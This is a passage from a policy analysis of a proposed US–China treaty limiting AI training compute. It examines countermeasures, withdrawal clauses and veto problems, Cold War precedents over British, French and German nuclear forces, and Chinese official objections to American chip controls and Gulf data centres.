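A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that the law excuses as a response to another state's violation. The usual statement of the rules is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. States have never turned it into a treaty, but courts often treat its articles as evidence of customary international law.

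Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), an injured state may suspend only obligations that it owes to the state responsible for the violation, and only to make that state comply. The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Before acting, the injured state must demand compliance, announce its plans and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It must stop once the other state complies, and it may not use force.

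Under these conditions, a forbidden training run would make a poor countermeasure. China would owe its training limit to every member, including Brazil or Indonesia if they had joined, so a run in Hangzhou in response to something the Emirates or the United States had done would violate the other members' rights too. It would also be hard to reverse, because engineers would keep what they learned from the run even if they deleted the model.

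China could do better by withholding something it owed mainly to the United States, perhaps data about Chinese facilities or visas for American inspectors. The response would still have to be proportionate. Czechoslovakia lost on this point in the Danube judgment because taking most of the river was out of proportion to Hungary's failure to build its share of the dams. China would need no legal excuse to refuse approval for medium-sized training runs in California, since the Scher draft already allows it to do so.

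### Withdrawal clauses

Most arms-control treaties let a state leave without proving that anyone broke them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows five members to have nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them, contains the standard wording in Article X. A member may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council three months in advance. The word "decides" leaves the judgement largely to the departing state. Other governments can dispute whether it acted in good faith or followed the procedure, as many have over North Korea's withdrawal.

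A treaty with no withdrawal clause is harder to leave. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give at least 12 months' notice.

| Agreement | Notice | Reason needed | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | None | No exit in the first years |
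| NPT, 1968 | 3 months | Supreme interests | Statement of the events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Supreme interests | Statement of the events |
| Nuclear weapons ban treaty, 2017 | 12 months | Supreme interests | No exit during a war the state is fighting |
| Scher draft, 2025 | 12 months | Supreme interests | Removal or disabling of large chip clusters |
| Finke's proposal, 2026 | 4 months | Extraordinary circumstances | None specified |

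The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 would give Chinese diplomats a useful precedent. The treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. As Finke recounts, George W. Bush said it kept the government from defending Americans against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". The United States therefore left a treaty between two powers partly because of what other states might do. China could make the same argument about computing power in Abu Dhabi, and the link to the United States would be closer, because American companies would be operating the chips.

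Article XV of the Scher draft uses the NPT's wording but attaches much heavier conditions to withdrawal. During the 12-month notice period, a withdrawing state must cooperate until inspectors can certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. It must send its advanced chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

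After leaving the treaty, China also remains exposed to "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which any member may take on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other members promise not to retaliate for a properly limited action or treat it as a provocation.

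This changes the earlier comparison between staying and leaving, which assumed that China could race once it left. If staying beside an exempt campus is worth 50 to China and a race is worth 60, China has a reason to leave. But a lawful exit under Article XV would require it to give up all its large clusters, and might be worth only 20. China would do better to stay, or to find an exit that let it keep its chips. It could try suspending the treaty for material breach, since nothing in Article XV requires a suspending state to surrender hardware. American lawyers would reply that the draft's strict exit rules show that its parties meant to rule out easier exits. China could also break the treaty.

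Finke warns in general terms that violations become more likely when an agreement leaves its members too little sovereignty. The proposed notice period for withdrawal is only four months, and the reasoning behind it resembles the problem of an exempt partner. Finke imagines a non-member that was well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who could leave in that time would have a chance to stay ahead.

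Finke regards this as the representative reason for leaving, and would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no such non-member existed. The agreement would be between China and the NATO countries, leaving the Gulf states and Israel outside. The length of the notice period matters considerably to China, because a campus with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish about four runs of 10^26 FLOP during four months of notice and a dozen during twelve, while China remained bound. Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless the parties settled on conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two more. China could then leave by waiting out the five years and declining to renew.

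### How the law treats each exemption

A *written carve-out* gives China the weakest claim. Under Article 20 of the rules on state responsibility, consent makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful toward the state that consented. If China signed a treaty that let the Emirates train up to 10^26 FLOP, a run of that size would not violate the treaty, and China could not call it unforeseen. Consent covers only what China agreed to, so a clause that allowed 100,000 chips would not excuse a million. China could still invoke its supreme interests and withdraw, but other governments would ask what had changed since it signed.

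If the Emirates stayed outside the agreement, they could not breach it, because Article 34 of the Vienna Convention says that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. But the United States could, because Scher and colleagues would deny non-members any chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If American officials approved a new shipment to an unsupervised Emirati campus, the United States would be in breach even if the campus never trained anything. If the chips were delivered before the treaty took effect, China would have no violation to cite and would have to rely on the withdrawal clause, which fits this case better than any other.

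Responsibility is most complicated for a *tolerated violation*. Suppose the Emirates had joined and the campus finished a forbidden run. The Emirates would be responsible, because members must not permit such runs within their jurisdiction, even by private companies. American responsibility would depend on what officials in Washington knew and did:

- Article IV of the draft requires any member that discovers a run above the limit to report it. If American intelligence found the run and the government kept quiet, the United States would have committed a breach of its own.
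- Members must also restrain any "entity" within their jurisdiction. If OpenAI carried out the run, China could argue that this covers an American company working abroad, since states often regulate their companies' foreign conduct.
- Under Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another to commit a violation that would also be wrongful for itself. Sending more chips after learning of the run could count as help. Merely failing to object probably would not.

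China could hold both the United States and the Emirates responsible for the same act if both had contributed to it. If only the Emirates were responsible, China's countermeasures would be limited to withholding what it owed the Emirates, which might be very little. To put lawful pressure on the United States, China would need evidence of what American officials knew, and the best evidence would probably come from spies it did not want to expose. The duty to report applies to China too, so it could not lawfully delay reporting a discovery until the timing suited it.

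*Uncounted compute* gives China no violation to cite, as long as American chips abroad train nothing above the limit. Article 60 requires the violation of a provision, and China could not meet that requirement by complaining that the United States had defeated the spirit of a quota. A non-circumvention clause, which forbids states to evade a treaty's limits through others, could supply the missing provision. Without such a clause, China would again depend on the withdrawal clause.

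### When the accused state's patron has a veto

Before using any of these routes over a tolerated violation, China would have to deal with the draft's own dispute procedure. Under Article XI, China would notify the Emirates of its concern, and the Emirates would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, China could take the matter to the Executive Council. The Council may order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, but only after it determines that a violation occurred.

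The draft does not require a member to recuse itself when its partner is accused. Since the Council needs consensus, the United States could block both the inspection that might prove a violation and the finding that one occurred. It could do the same if China accused it directly, and China could do so for a partner in Pakistan.

In the Scher draft, one friendly vote is enough to stop a challenge inspection. These inspections are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

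A deadlock would leave the Council without a finding for or against the Emirates, and each government would be free to announce its own. China could then say that it had tried the agreed procedure, turn to Article 60 or countermeasures, and cite the American veto as evidence that the United States was shielding a violation. The United States would answer that the Council was the proper judge and had found no violation.

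The draft also leaves China a more dangerous response, because a member can take Protective Actions without the Council's approval. After trying sanctions or other pressure, or immediately in an emergency, China could cite the draft's presumption that a forbidden run is aimed at superintelligence. It could then claim a right to sabotage the Abu Dhabi campus with a cyberattack while remaining a member in good standing. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it could condemn China only by consensus, so China could veto the condemnation.

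The United States would have promised not to retaliate for a proportionate action, but it would certainly dispute that this one was proportionate. If the Emirates had never joined, they would not have agreed to any of this and would keep the UN Charter's protection against the use of force. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but China has little reason to wait when the accused state's patron can prevent one.

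### What a legal right adds without a court

No court could settle such a dispute unless both governments consented. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never given such acceptance. Article 66 of the Vienna Convention would send a dispute about material breach only to conciliators, whose report is not binding, and China has a reservation to that article. Either country could veto enforcement by the Security Council.

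A legal right would still affect what other governments could do. If China's response was a lawful countermeasure, the United States could not lawfully answer it with countermeasures of its own, and members who wanted to keep trading with China would have a respectable reason to do so. Finke assumes that, without technical means to shut down each other's chips, great powers would comply mainly because violations damage their reputations. A plausible legal case reduces that damage. It is useful to China if some of the governments whose trade and cooperation it wants accept the case, even if Washington does not.

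Legal rules can also lead states to retaliate in smaller steps. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and alleged American violations. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld missile data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It described these steps as proportionate and reversible countermeasures. No court ruled on either government's claims. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits.

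China and the United States might likewise retaliate by suspending data exchanges and inspections while still observing the training limits. Washington and Moscow could tolerate a long gap in inspections because nuclear arsenals take years to expand, but a large data center campus could finish a prohibited training run within hours. Without inspections, neither China nor the United States could be confident for long that the other was still complying.

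## How Moscow treated British and French nuclear forces

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear limits that applied only to themselves, although Britain and France, both members of the American-led NATO alliance, also had nuclear weapons. A missile from a British submarine would have done much the same damage to Moscow as one from an American submarine, yet no treaty counted it. This is the closest precedent for an AI agreement that limits two powers but not one side's partners. Soviet and Russian leaders complained about the omission for half a century, but they still signed one agreement after another.

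### A claim to extra submarines, 1972

The 1972 Interim Agreement, negotiated in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze missile launchers for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' copy, *Interim Agreement* (1972), includes the statements negotiators made alongside the text. The agreement allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950. By the Soviet count, Britain and France had or were building another nine submarines with 144 launchers.

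Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov read out a unilateral statement that Moscow would accept NATO as a whole having up to 50 submarines with 800 launchers. If the allies went beyond the submarines they already had in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would "have the right to a corresponding increase" in its own. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied a week later that Washington did not accept the argument as valid. On 26 May both men repeated their positions, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreement that day.

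Moscow therefore signed knowing that the treaty did not include its claim and that the United States had rejected the claim twice. Semenov's statement that the agreement "only partially compensates" for the West's advantage in missile submarines suggests that Moscow tolerated this because it saw its higher ceiling as partial compensation. The Soviet ceiling exceeded the American one by 18 submarines, twice the size of the allied fleet.

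The claim was hardly tested, because France was still completing the submarines in the Soviet count when the agreement's five-year term ended in October 1977. The next French submarine, *L'Inflexible*, entered service only in 1985, and Moscow seems never to have claimed an extra submarine in return. One French boat carried 16 launchers, less than 2 percent of the Soviet allowance. Brezhnev had already conceded the larger point in 1974, when he and Gerald Ford agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with allied forces uncounted. SALT II, of 1979, dealt with allies only through a promise not to circumvent the treaty through other states.

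### The demand to count British and French missiles

The argument over British and French forces became harder to resolve when it returned in the dispute over missiles in Europe. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1979 NATO decided to respond by deploying 108 fast Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles, all American, unless negotiations made them unnecessary by late 1983.

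When formal talks opened in November 1981, Washington proposed that neither side have any medium-range missiles. Moscow proposed limiting each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, with British and French forces counted in NATO's share, according to a 1982 White House statement held by the Reagan Library. In December 1982 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 250 to about 162 to match the number of British and French missiles, according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*.

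The United States would have deployed no missiles under this offer. A Pentagon official in Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise* described it as "zero missiles for the U.S. and hundreds for them". Counting missiles instead of warheads also helped Moscow, since 162 SS-20s would carry 486 warheads. Andropov later offered to discuss warheads instead, but Time's *Diplomacy* notes that he still wanted British and French forces in the total. The CIA (1983) thought Moscow might also insist on extra launchers of its own to offset any American cruise missiles that augmented the British and French ones.

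Barton's *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies* uses British archives to show that American officials promised Britain in September 1981, before the talks began, that the negotiations would neither include British and French forces nor compensate Moscow for them. In return, Britain publicly supported the American zero proposal, which British officials privately disliked. They also had private doubts about their own argument that the British force was "strategic" and so belonged in other talks. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, wrote that Britain's interest in exclusion was "rather stronger than our logical case for it".

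The Soviet argument had no legal force, but it won support in West Germany. The former chancellor Willy Brandt and his adviser Egon Bahr took up the call for compensation. By September 1982, Barton reports, members of their Social Democratic Party commonly thought that Moscow should keep some SS-20s to balance the British and French missiles. This mattered because NATO needed West German support to deploy its own missiles.

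Moscow walked out of the talks in November 1983 because the American missiles had started to arrive. Ten days earlier the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, had told his American counterpart that Moscow would accept equal cuts of 572 on each side, which would have cancelled the American deployment. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that he also offered to set the issue of British and French forces aside for the time being. Moscow evidently cared more about keeping the Pershing IIs out of Germany than about weapons that Britain and France had owned for years.

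### Why Gorbachev let it go

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and at first kept up Soviet pressure over British and French nuclear forces. That October he proposed separate talks with the two countries. The Los Angeles Times (1985) put their arsenals at about 150 warheads each, with plans for a combined total of more than 1,200 within ten years. If Soviet policy had depended only on warhead numbers, this planned growth should have hardened it.

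In January 1986 Gorbachev instead proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, and British and American diplomats noticed that he no longer seemed to want compensation for allied forces. To stop those forces from growing, he proposed that Britain and France freeze their arsenals in a second stage, from 1990, and that the United States stop transferring long- and medium-range missiles to other countries. The transfer ban was aimed at the part of the British force that Washington controlled. British diplomats saw that it would cover Trident, the American missile that Britain was buying for its next submarines.

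Within the year Gorbachev had dropped these conditions from the medium-range missile deal as well. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recommended leaving British and French forces aside, according to documents discussed in a Hoover Press volume. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) records that on 8 October 1986 Gorbachev suggested to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, that Moscow could make concessions on these forces. Three days later, at his summit with Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik, he proposed a draft that covered only American and Soviet missiles, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The offer still depended on limits to American missile defence until he removed that link on 28 February 1987.

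Gorbachev's reasons for the concession had little to do with Britain or France. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, stress the strain the arms race put on the Soviet economy and the trust that grew out of two summits. Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple", and a treaty would remove them. His colleague Alexander Yakovlev added that Moscow needed a missile treaty soon if it hoped to sign a larger one on strategic weapons before Reagan left office. The concession also carried little military risk, because Britain and France had some 300 warheads while the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads that the missile treaty would not limit.

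The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres but did not cover British or French forces. It expired in August 2019 after the United States withdrew (National Security Archive, 2019). Washington's main reason was an alleged Russian violation, but Donald Trump also complained about the missiles of China, which had never joined. China's position outside the treaty therefore contributed to its end, but it was the United States, rather than Moscow, that cited a third state's missiles as a reason to leave.

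### The 72 missiles that Moscow would not ignore

One allied force did hold up the treaty. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IAs, ageing missiles with a range of about 750 kilometres, and the United States kept the nuclear warheads for them. In late April 1987 Soviet negotiators demanded their removal too. According to Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, which draws on German archives, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained that the Americans called the missiles German and the Germans called the warheads American, so neither would negotiate about them. Chinese diplomats could meet the same refusals over a campus that G42 owns and OpenAI operates.

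Bonn refused in public, with a defence ministry spokesman saying in July that West Germany would keep the missiles as long as it faced superior Soviet conventional forces, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). In private, Shevardnadze had already asked what might help Bonn give them up "voluntarily", and whether a worldwide ban on the longer-range missiles would be enough. Gorbachev offered that ban two weeks later. On 18 August Kvitsinsky, by now the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, visited the West German foreign minister, who was on holiday in France, and suggested that West Germany take the initiative.

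On 26 August 1987, Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised, without consulting his allies, to dismantle West Germany's Pershing IA missiles if the superpowers carried out their treaty. In a statement that day, the White House listed his conditions as it understood them: worldwide elimination of the American and Soviet missiles, satisfactory verification, ratification, and destruction on schedule (Reagan Library, 1987). It also said that the Pershing IAs "have not been and will not be" a subject for American-Soviet talks. Moscow thus got the missiles removed, while Washington and Bonn kept the principle that two powers do not bargain over a third country's weapons. West Germany finished dismantling the missiles in autumn 1991.

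The White House statement dates Kohl's pledge to late August, so Moscow made its concession before Bonn did. Savranskaya and Blanton instead place Kohl's decision before 9 July, which would make Gorbachev's worldwide ban a reward for it. Kohl gave up little of military value, since the missiles would have reached the end of their working lives in the early 1990s. His coalition partner already wanted to get rid of them.

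### New START and its expiry

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. By 2023 Britain and France had about 400 deployed warheads between them, roughly a quarter of that limit.

Vladimir Putin announced Russia's suspension of New START on 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the West sought Russia's strategic defeat and, by his account, helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The foreign ministry repeated an older complaint that the United States had improperly removed some of its own launchers from the count.

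When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, he raised the British and French arsenals in response to a NATO statement urging Russia to comply with the treaty. He said that the allies had in effect applied to join, and that Moscow would have to know how their arsenals would count before it returned to discussing the treaty. This seems to have been more a condition for returning than a reason for suspending. In March 2021, weeks after Moscow and Washington extended the treaty by five years, Britain had raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads. Russia criticised the decision but stayed in the treaty. By 2023 the allied arsenals had changed much less than Russia's relations with the West. After the suspension, Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits, which still did not cover British or French warheads.

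In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, provided that the United States did the same. He warned against American missile defence plans but set no condition about Britain or France. Washington never formally accepted. A few days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Russian officials want Britain and France included in any new treaty, and often raise this when Washington says that China should take part. The demand is a convenient reply and probably also sincere, but Moscow has not made it a condition of observing the old limits in the meantime.

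### What decided each outcome

| Case | Allied weapons at issue | Soviet or Russian limit | Control | Moscow's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | 144 submarine launchers | 950 | British and French | Claimed a right to match growth, then signed |
| Missile talks, 1982 | 162 missiles | 300, proposed | British and French | Demanded that they count |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | About 300 warheads | No medium-range missiles | British and French | Left them out |
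| Pershing IA, 1987 | 72 missiles | No medium-range missiles | German missiles, American warheads | Pressed until Bonn promised to scrap them |
| New START, 2023 | About 400 warheads | 1,550 | British and French | Suspended, but promised to keep the limits |

The size of the allied force relative to the limit poorly predicts how Moscow responded. British and French missiles were an obstacle to agreement when the proposed Soviet limit was 300, but Gorbachev accepted them when it was zero. He could do so because the Soviet Union had thousands of strategic warheads outside the treaty, and a few hundred British and French ones could not take away its ability to retaliate.

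American control better explains which allied weapons Moscow insisted on including. Moscow gave way on British and French forces, which London and Paris could keep out of the negotiations even if Washington wanted them included. It held out over West Germany's 72 old Pershing IA missiles, which were useless without American warheads. But the Pershing IAs also belonged to a class of weapon that the treaty was about to abolish, and West Germany was politically divided and willing to give them up for little in return, so American control may not be the whole explanation.

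When Moscow demanded compensation seems to have depended on the value of the agreement and the state of relations. It made the demand in 1982, when it had little hope of a treaty it liked, and dropped it in 1986, when Gorbachev badly wanted one. Putin revived it during a war. Moscow did not abandon a limit mainly because of British or French weapons in any of these cases.

### How far the comparison holds for compute

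Some partner compute depends more on the United States than the rest. A European gigafactory that trained European models for European customers would be somewhat like the French submarine force, since Washington would have no right to command it and would gain little from it directly. Stargate UAE is closer to the Pershing IA, since both have a local owner but need an American component to work. If these comparisons hold, China would press hardest over compute in the Gulf and might complain about European compute without doing much about it.

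Kohl's solution would be harder to repeat in Abu Dhabi, because he gave up nearly obsolete missiles, while the Emirates would be giving up a new campus that they expect to rely on for income after oil. American submarines offer a more useful model. Some operated from Holy Loch in Scotland, and Semenov's statement called for such foreign bases to close. The bases stayed open, but every American submarine counted against the American limit wherever it docked. Negotiators could likewise count an OpenAI training run in Abu Dhabi against the American allowance. The case for counting chips that Americans can use remotely is stronger than the case for counting allied missiles was, because Washington could not use French submarines.

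Speed is a more serious difference. *L'Inflexible* took five years to go from keel laying to service, and the 1985 forecast was that British and French warheads would quadruple in a decade. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the world's stock of AI chips quadruples in about 14 months. Moscow had time to state a claim and wait to see whether allied forces grew. Beijing might have only a few months between the first chip deliveries and a completed training run, and might not know how the chips were being used during that time.

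AI also has no obvious equivalent of the Soviet reserve. Beyond a certain point, additional warheads add little, because each side can already destroy the other. Nobody knows whether AI has such a point. If a lead in compute can turn into a lasting lead in capability, China would find it harder to overlook US allies' chips than Gorbachev did to overlook British and French warheads, however much it valued the agreement.

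China would find growth in allied computing power harder to match than the Soviet Union would have found new allied submarines. Soviet shipyards could have built the extra submarines that Semenov claimed the right to build, without Western help. China could answer new computing capacity in Abu Dhabi only with chips that it made itself or that Washington let it buy. A Chinese version of Semenov's 1972 statement would therefore need to take effect before the chips arrived, for example when construction started. It would also need a response that did not depend on hardware, such as refusing, as the Scher draft allows, to approve American training runs.

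## What Beijing says about American technology controls and AI rules

Chinese officials regularly object to American technology policy in nearly the same words, which they could reuse if Washington exempted a partner's data centres from an AI agreement. But they developed that language to complain about Washington withholding chips, and an exemption would instead let a partner keep its chips.

### From a narrow promise to an accusation

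The best-known phrase in this dispute, "small yard, high fence," means guarding a few technologies very strictly and leaving the rest of trade alone. Samm Sacks and Lorand Laskai, two American researchers on Chinese technology policy, used it in 2018 to argue against sweeping restrictions, and the Biden administration later adopted it.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the standard US account of the chip controls in an April 2023 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023). He described them as "tailored measures" covering a narrow slice of technology. He said they targeted only "a small number of countries intent on challenging us militarily", not emerging economies, and denied Beijing's charge that they were a "technology blockade".

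Sullivan returned to Brookings in October 2024, where the host said that some people had applauded "the now famous phrase" and others had criticised it (Brookings, 2024). One difficulty was that a small yard did not suit the administration's larger aim, which The Wire China describes as staying several generations ahead of China in advanced technology. A government determined to keep its lead will be tempted to control sales to third countries as well, as the rule of November 2026 does for Malaysia, Brazil and others. The Trump administration never made Sullivan's promise about emerging economies, but Chinese diplomats can still quote it.

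*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper by China's State Council Information Office, accuses a handful of countries of a "small yard with high fences" mentality and of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". Sullivan had used the phrase to emphasise how narrow the controls were. The white paper focuses instead on the countries they exclude, and presents developing countries as well as China as harmed.

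Beijing also still makes the older charge. On 16 July 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian again opposed technological blockades in AI, according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026).

### The official arguments

Beijing's most common charge in 2026 was that Washington *overstretches national security*, meaning it treats ordinary commerce as a threat. In July, Xi asked other countries to oppose this in AI, along with "placing one country's security over that of others" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). China's commerce ministry made the same charge in October, after Washington told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

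Officials also object to lists they consider discriminatory. On 12 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought Nvidia H200 chips despite American controls. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said she did not know about the case, then criticised Washington for "setting up discriminatory lists of various kinds", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

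Beijing has complained about exclusive blocs since at least 2023, when the Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It now directs this complaint mainly at Pax Silica, a non-binding American-led framework for cooperation on AI and its supply chains. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026) welcomed this as a boost to the country's technology partnership with the United States.

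In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* that the State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 governments that they could not also join China's rival framework. The drafters wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Lin replied on 19 August that each country "has the right to choose its partners", according to *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026).

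On 17 November, a day after the new chip rule appeared, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of *long-arm jurisdiction*, which means applying one country's law to conduct in another. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries.

The charge of *double standards* appears most clearly in the white paper's passage on AUKUS, the plan by the United States and Britain to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The Chinese government objects that the plan would involve the first transfer of naval reactors and weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, and argues that this conflicts with the object and purpose of the NPT.

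Finally, Beijing claims *equal rights to develop AI*. The 2023 initiative calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries, whatever their size or political system. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for more computing power and data centres around the world, with support for developing countries. In June 2026 Mao said more bluntly that AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026).

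China has also built an institution around this claim. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil. Xinhua gives the organization's aims as cooperation, governance, safety and fairness, and does not mention a cap on training.

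Four months later the American chip rule covered two of the founders, Indonesia and Brazil. There is no evidence that their membership played a part, but Chinese diplomats could still imply that it did by mentioning the two dates together.

### Chips denied and chips allowed

Nearly all of these complaints are about what the United States denies China. On 17 November, Guo complained that Washington was suppressing Chinese technology and disrupting China's trade with third countries. The rule he was criticising appears not to affect the Emirates' privileged buyers, so G42 can receive chips without the licence that an Indonesian company now needs. Guo could have cited this as favouritism, but in Xinhua's account he did not.

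Two scholars at Shanghai International Studies University make much the same complaint about the Gulf. In *美国对沙特阿拉伯的芯片胁迫外交论析*, Niu and Sun (2025) call American policy toward Saudi Arabia "chip coercion diplomacy" and argue that the Biden administration repeatedly threatened to withhold chips to break up Saudi technology cooperation with China. They describe Saudi Arabia as a victim of American policy, which they say has held back technology across the region.

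*英媒给中沙AI合作泼冷水*, an article by Huang and Zhao in the Chinese-language Global Times, reports that Chinese experts saw no justification for Western interference in China's AI projects with Saudi Arabia. One project was AceGPT, a language model that a Saudi university developed with two institutions in Shenzhen. Some of the university's staff feared they would lose access to advanced chips by working with China.

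Both articles describe a period when Washington was still withholding chips from the Gulf. Washington has since approved large shipments, which gives Chinese writers more reason to complain of favouritism. Some may already have done so, about Israel or Europe as well as the Gulf, but the ministry statements above contain no such complaint.

Beijing's complaint about denial also goes beyond a demand for more chips. By May 2026 Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so the approvals covered up to 750,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE. Nvidia had delivered none of the H200s when three research assistants at a Fudan University centre for AI governance wrote *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

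They explain that the American government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. Accepting these terms could also look like accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. A bigger chip allowance might therefore not win China's consent to an exemption in Abu Dhabi, at least if Washington could later withdraw the licences.

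### China's own interest in partner compute

China has commercial reasons not to complain that the Gulf has too many chips. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reports that American critics feared chips sold to the Gulf states would end up in Chinese hands, partly because those states have close trade ties with China. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the Gulf deals as partly an attempt to have the region build on American rather than Chinese technology.

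Chinese companies are therefore competing for the same customers. A Chinese diplomat who told Abu Dhabi that it had too much computing power would make it harder for them to sell there. In July Xi promised an AI cooperation centre with the League of Arab States, to which Saudi Arabia and the Emirates belong.

Chinese companies also use data centres abroad, where they can still rent up to about 760 H100-equivalents without an American licence. Beijing would like that threshold to be higher. If Chinese negotiators asked for a treaty that assigned compute to the country of the company using it, OpenAI's chips in Abu Dhabi would count against the American limit, but chips that Alibaba rented in Malaysia would also count against the Chinese limit. Beijing might prefer a looser rule if Chinese companies relied heavily on rented chips.

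China wants to supply its own partners as well. In *Walls and wiring* (2026), an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, Ferenc Banhidi compares Chinese AI with the mobile networks that Huawei and ZTE sold to developing countries from the late 1990s. The two companies offered design, construction and training together, with loans from Chinese state banks. Banhidi argues that China now offers open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek in a similar way, along with cloud services and regional data centres, so that poorer countries need not build their own supercomputers.

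The article reads partly as an advertisement, but Chinese policy is consistent with what it says. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If China also means to run regional data centres, it will want an agreement that places few limits on compute in partner countries. If both host countries joined, the strict draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict a Chinese-run site in Pakistan as much as an American-run one in Abu Dhabi.

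For these reasons, Beijing might respond to an American exemption mainly by asking for a matching one, and only secondarily by asking the United States to end its own. Asking for a matching exemption would also be easier to reconcile with Beijing's claim that every country has a right to develop AI.

### From "you restrict others" to "you spare your friends"

A compute agreement would change China's grounds for complaint. At present China has accepted no limit, so its officials say that Washington restricts others and ask it to stop. After signing, China would have consented to the same limit as the United States. Its most obvious grievance would then be that Washington allowed a partner a looser limit.

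Chinese officials have already made this kind of argument in the passage on AUKUS. They start from a rule that both countries accept, then point to an American ally that receives something the rule was supposed to keep from it. Their request is fairly modest: that the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency discuss the inspection arrangements together and decide by consensus. The passage contains no threat to leave the NPT.

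The other arguments vary in how well they would work against an exemption:

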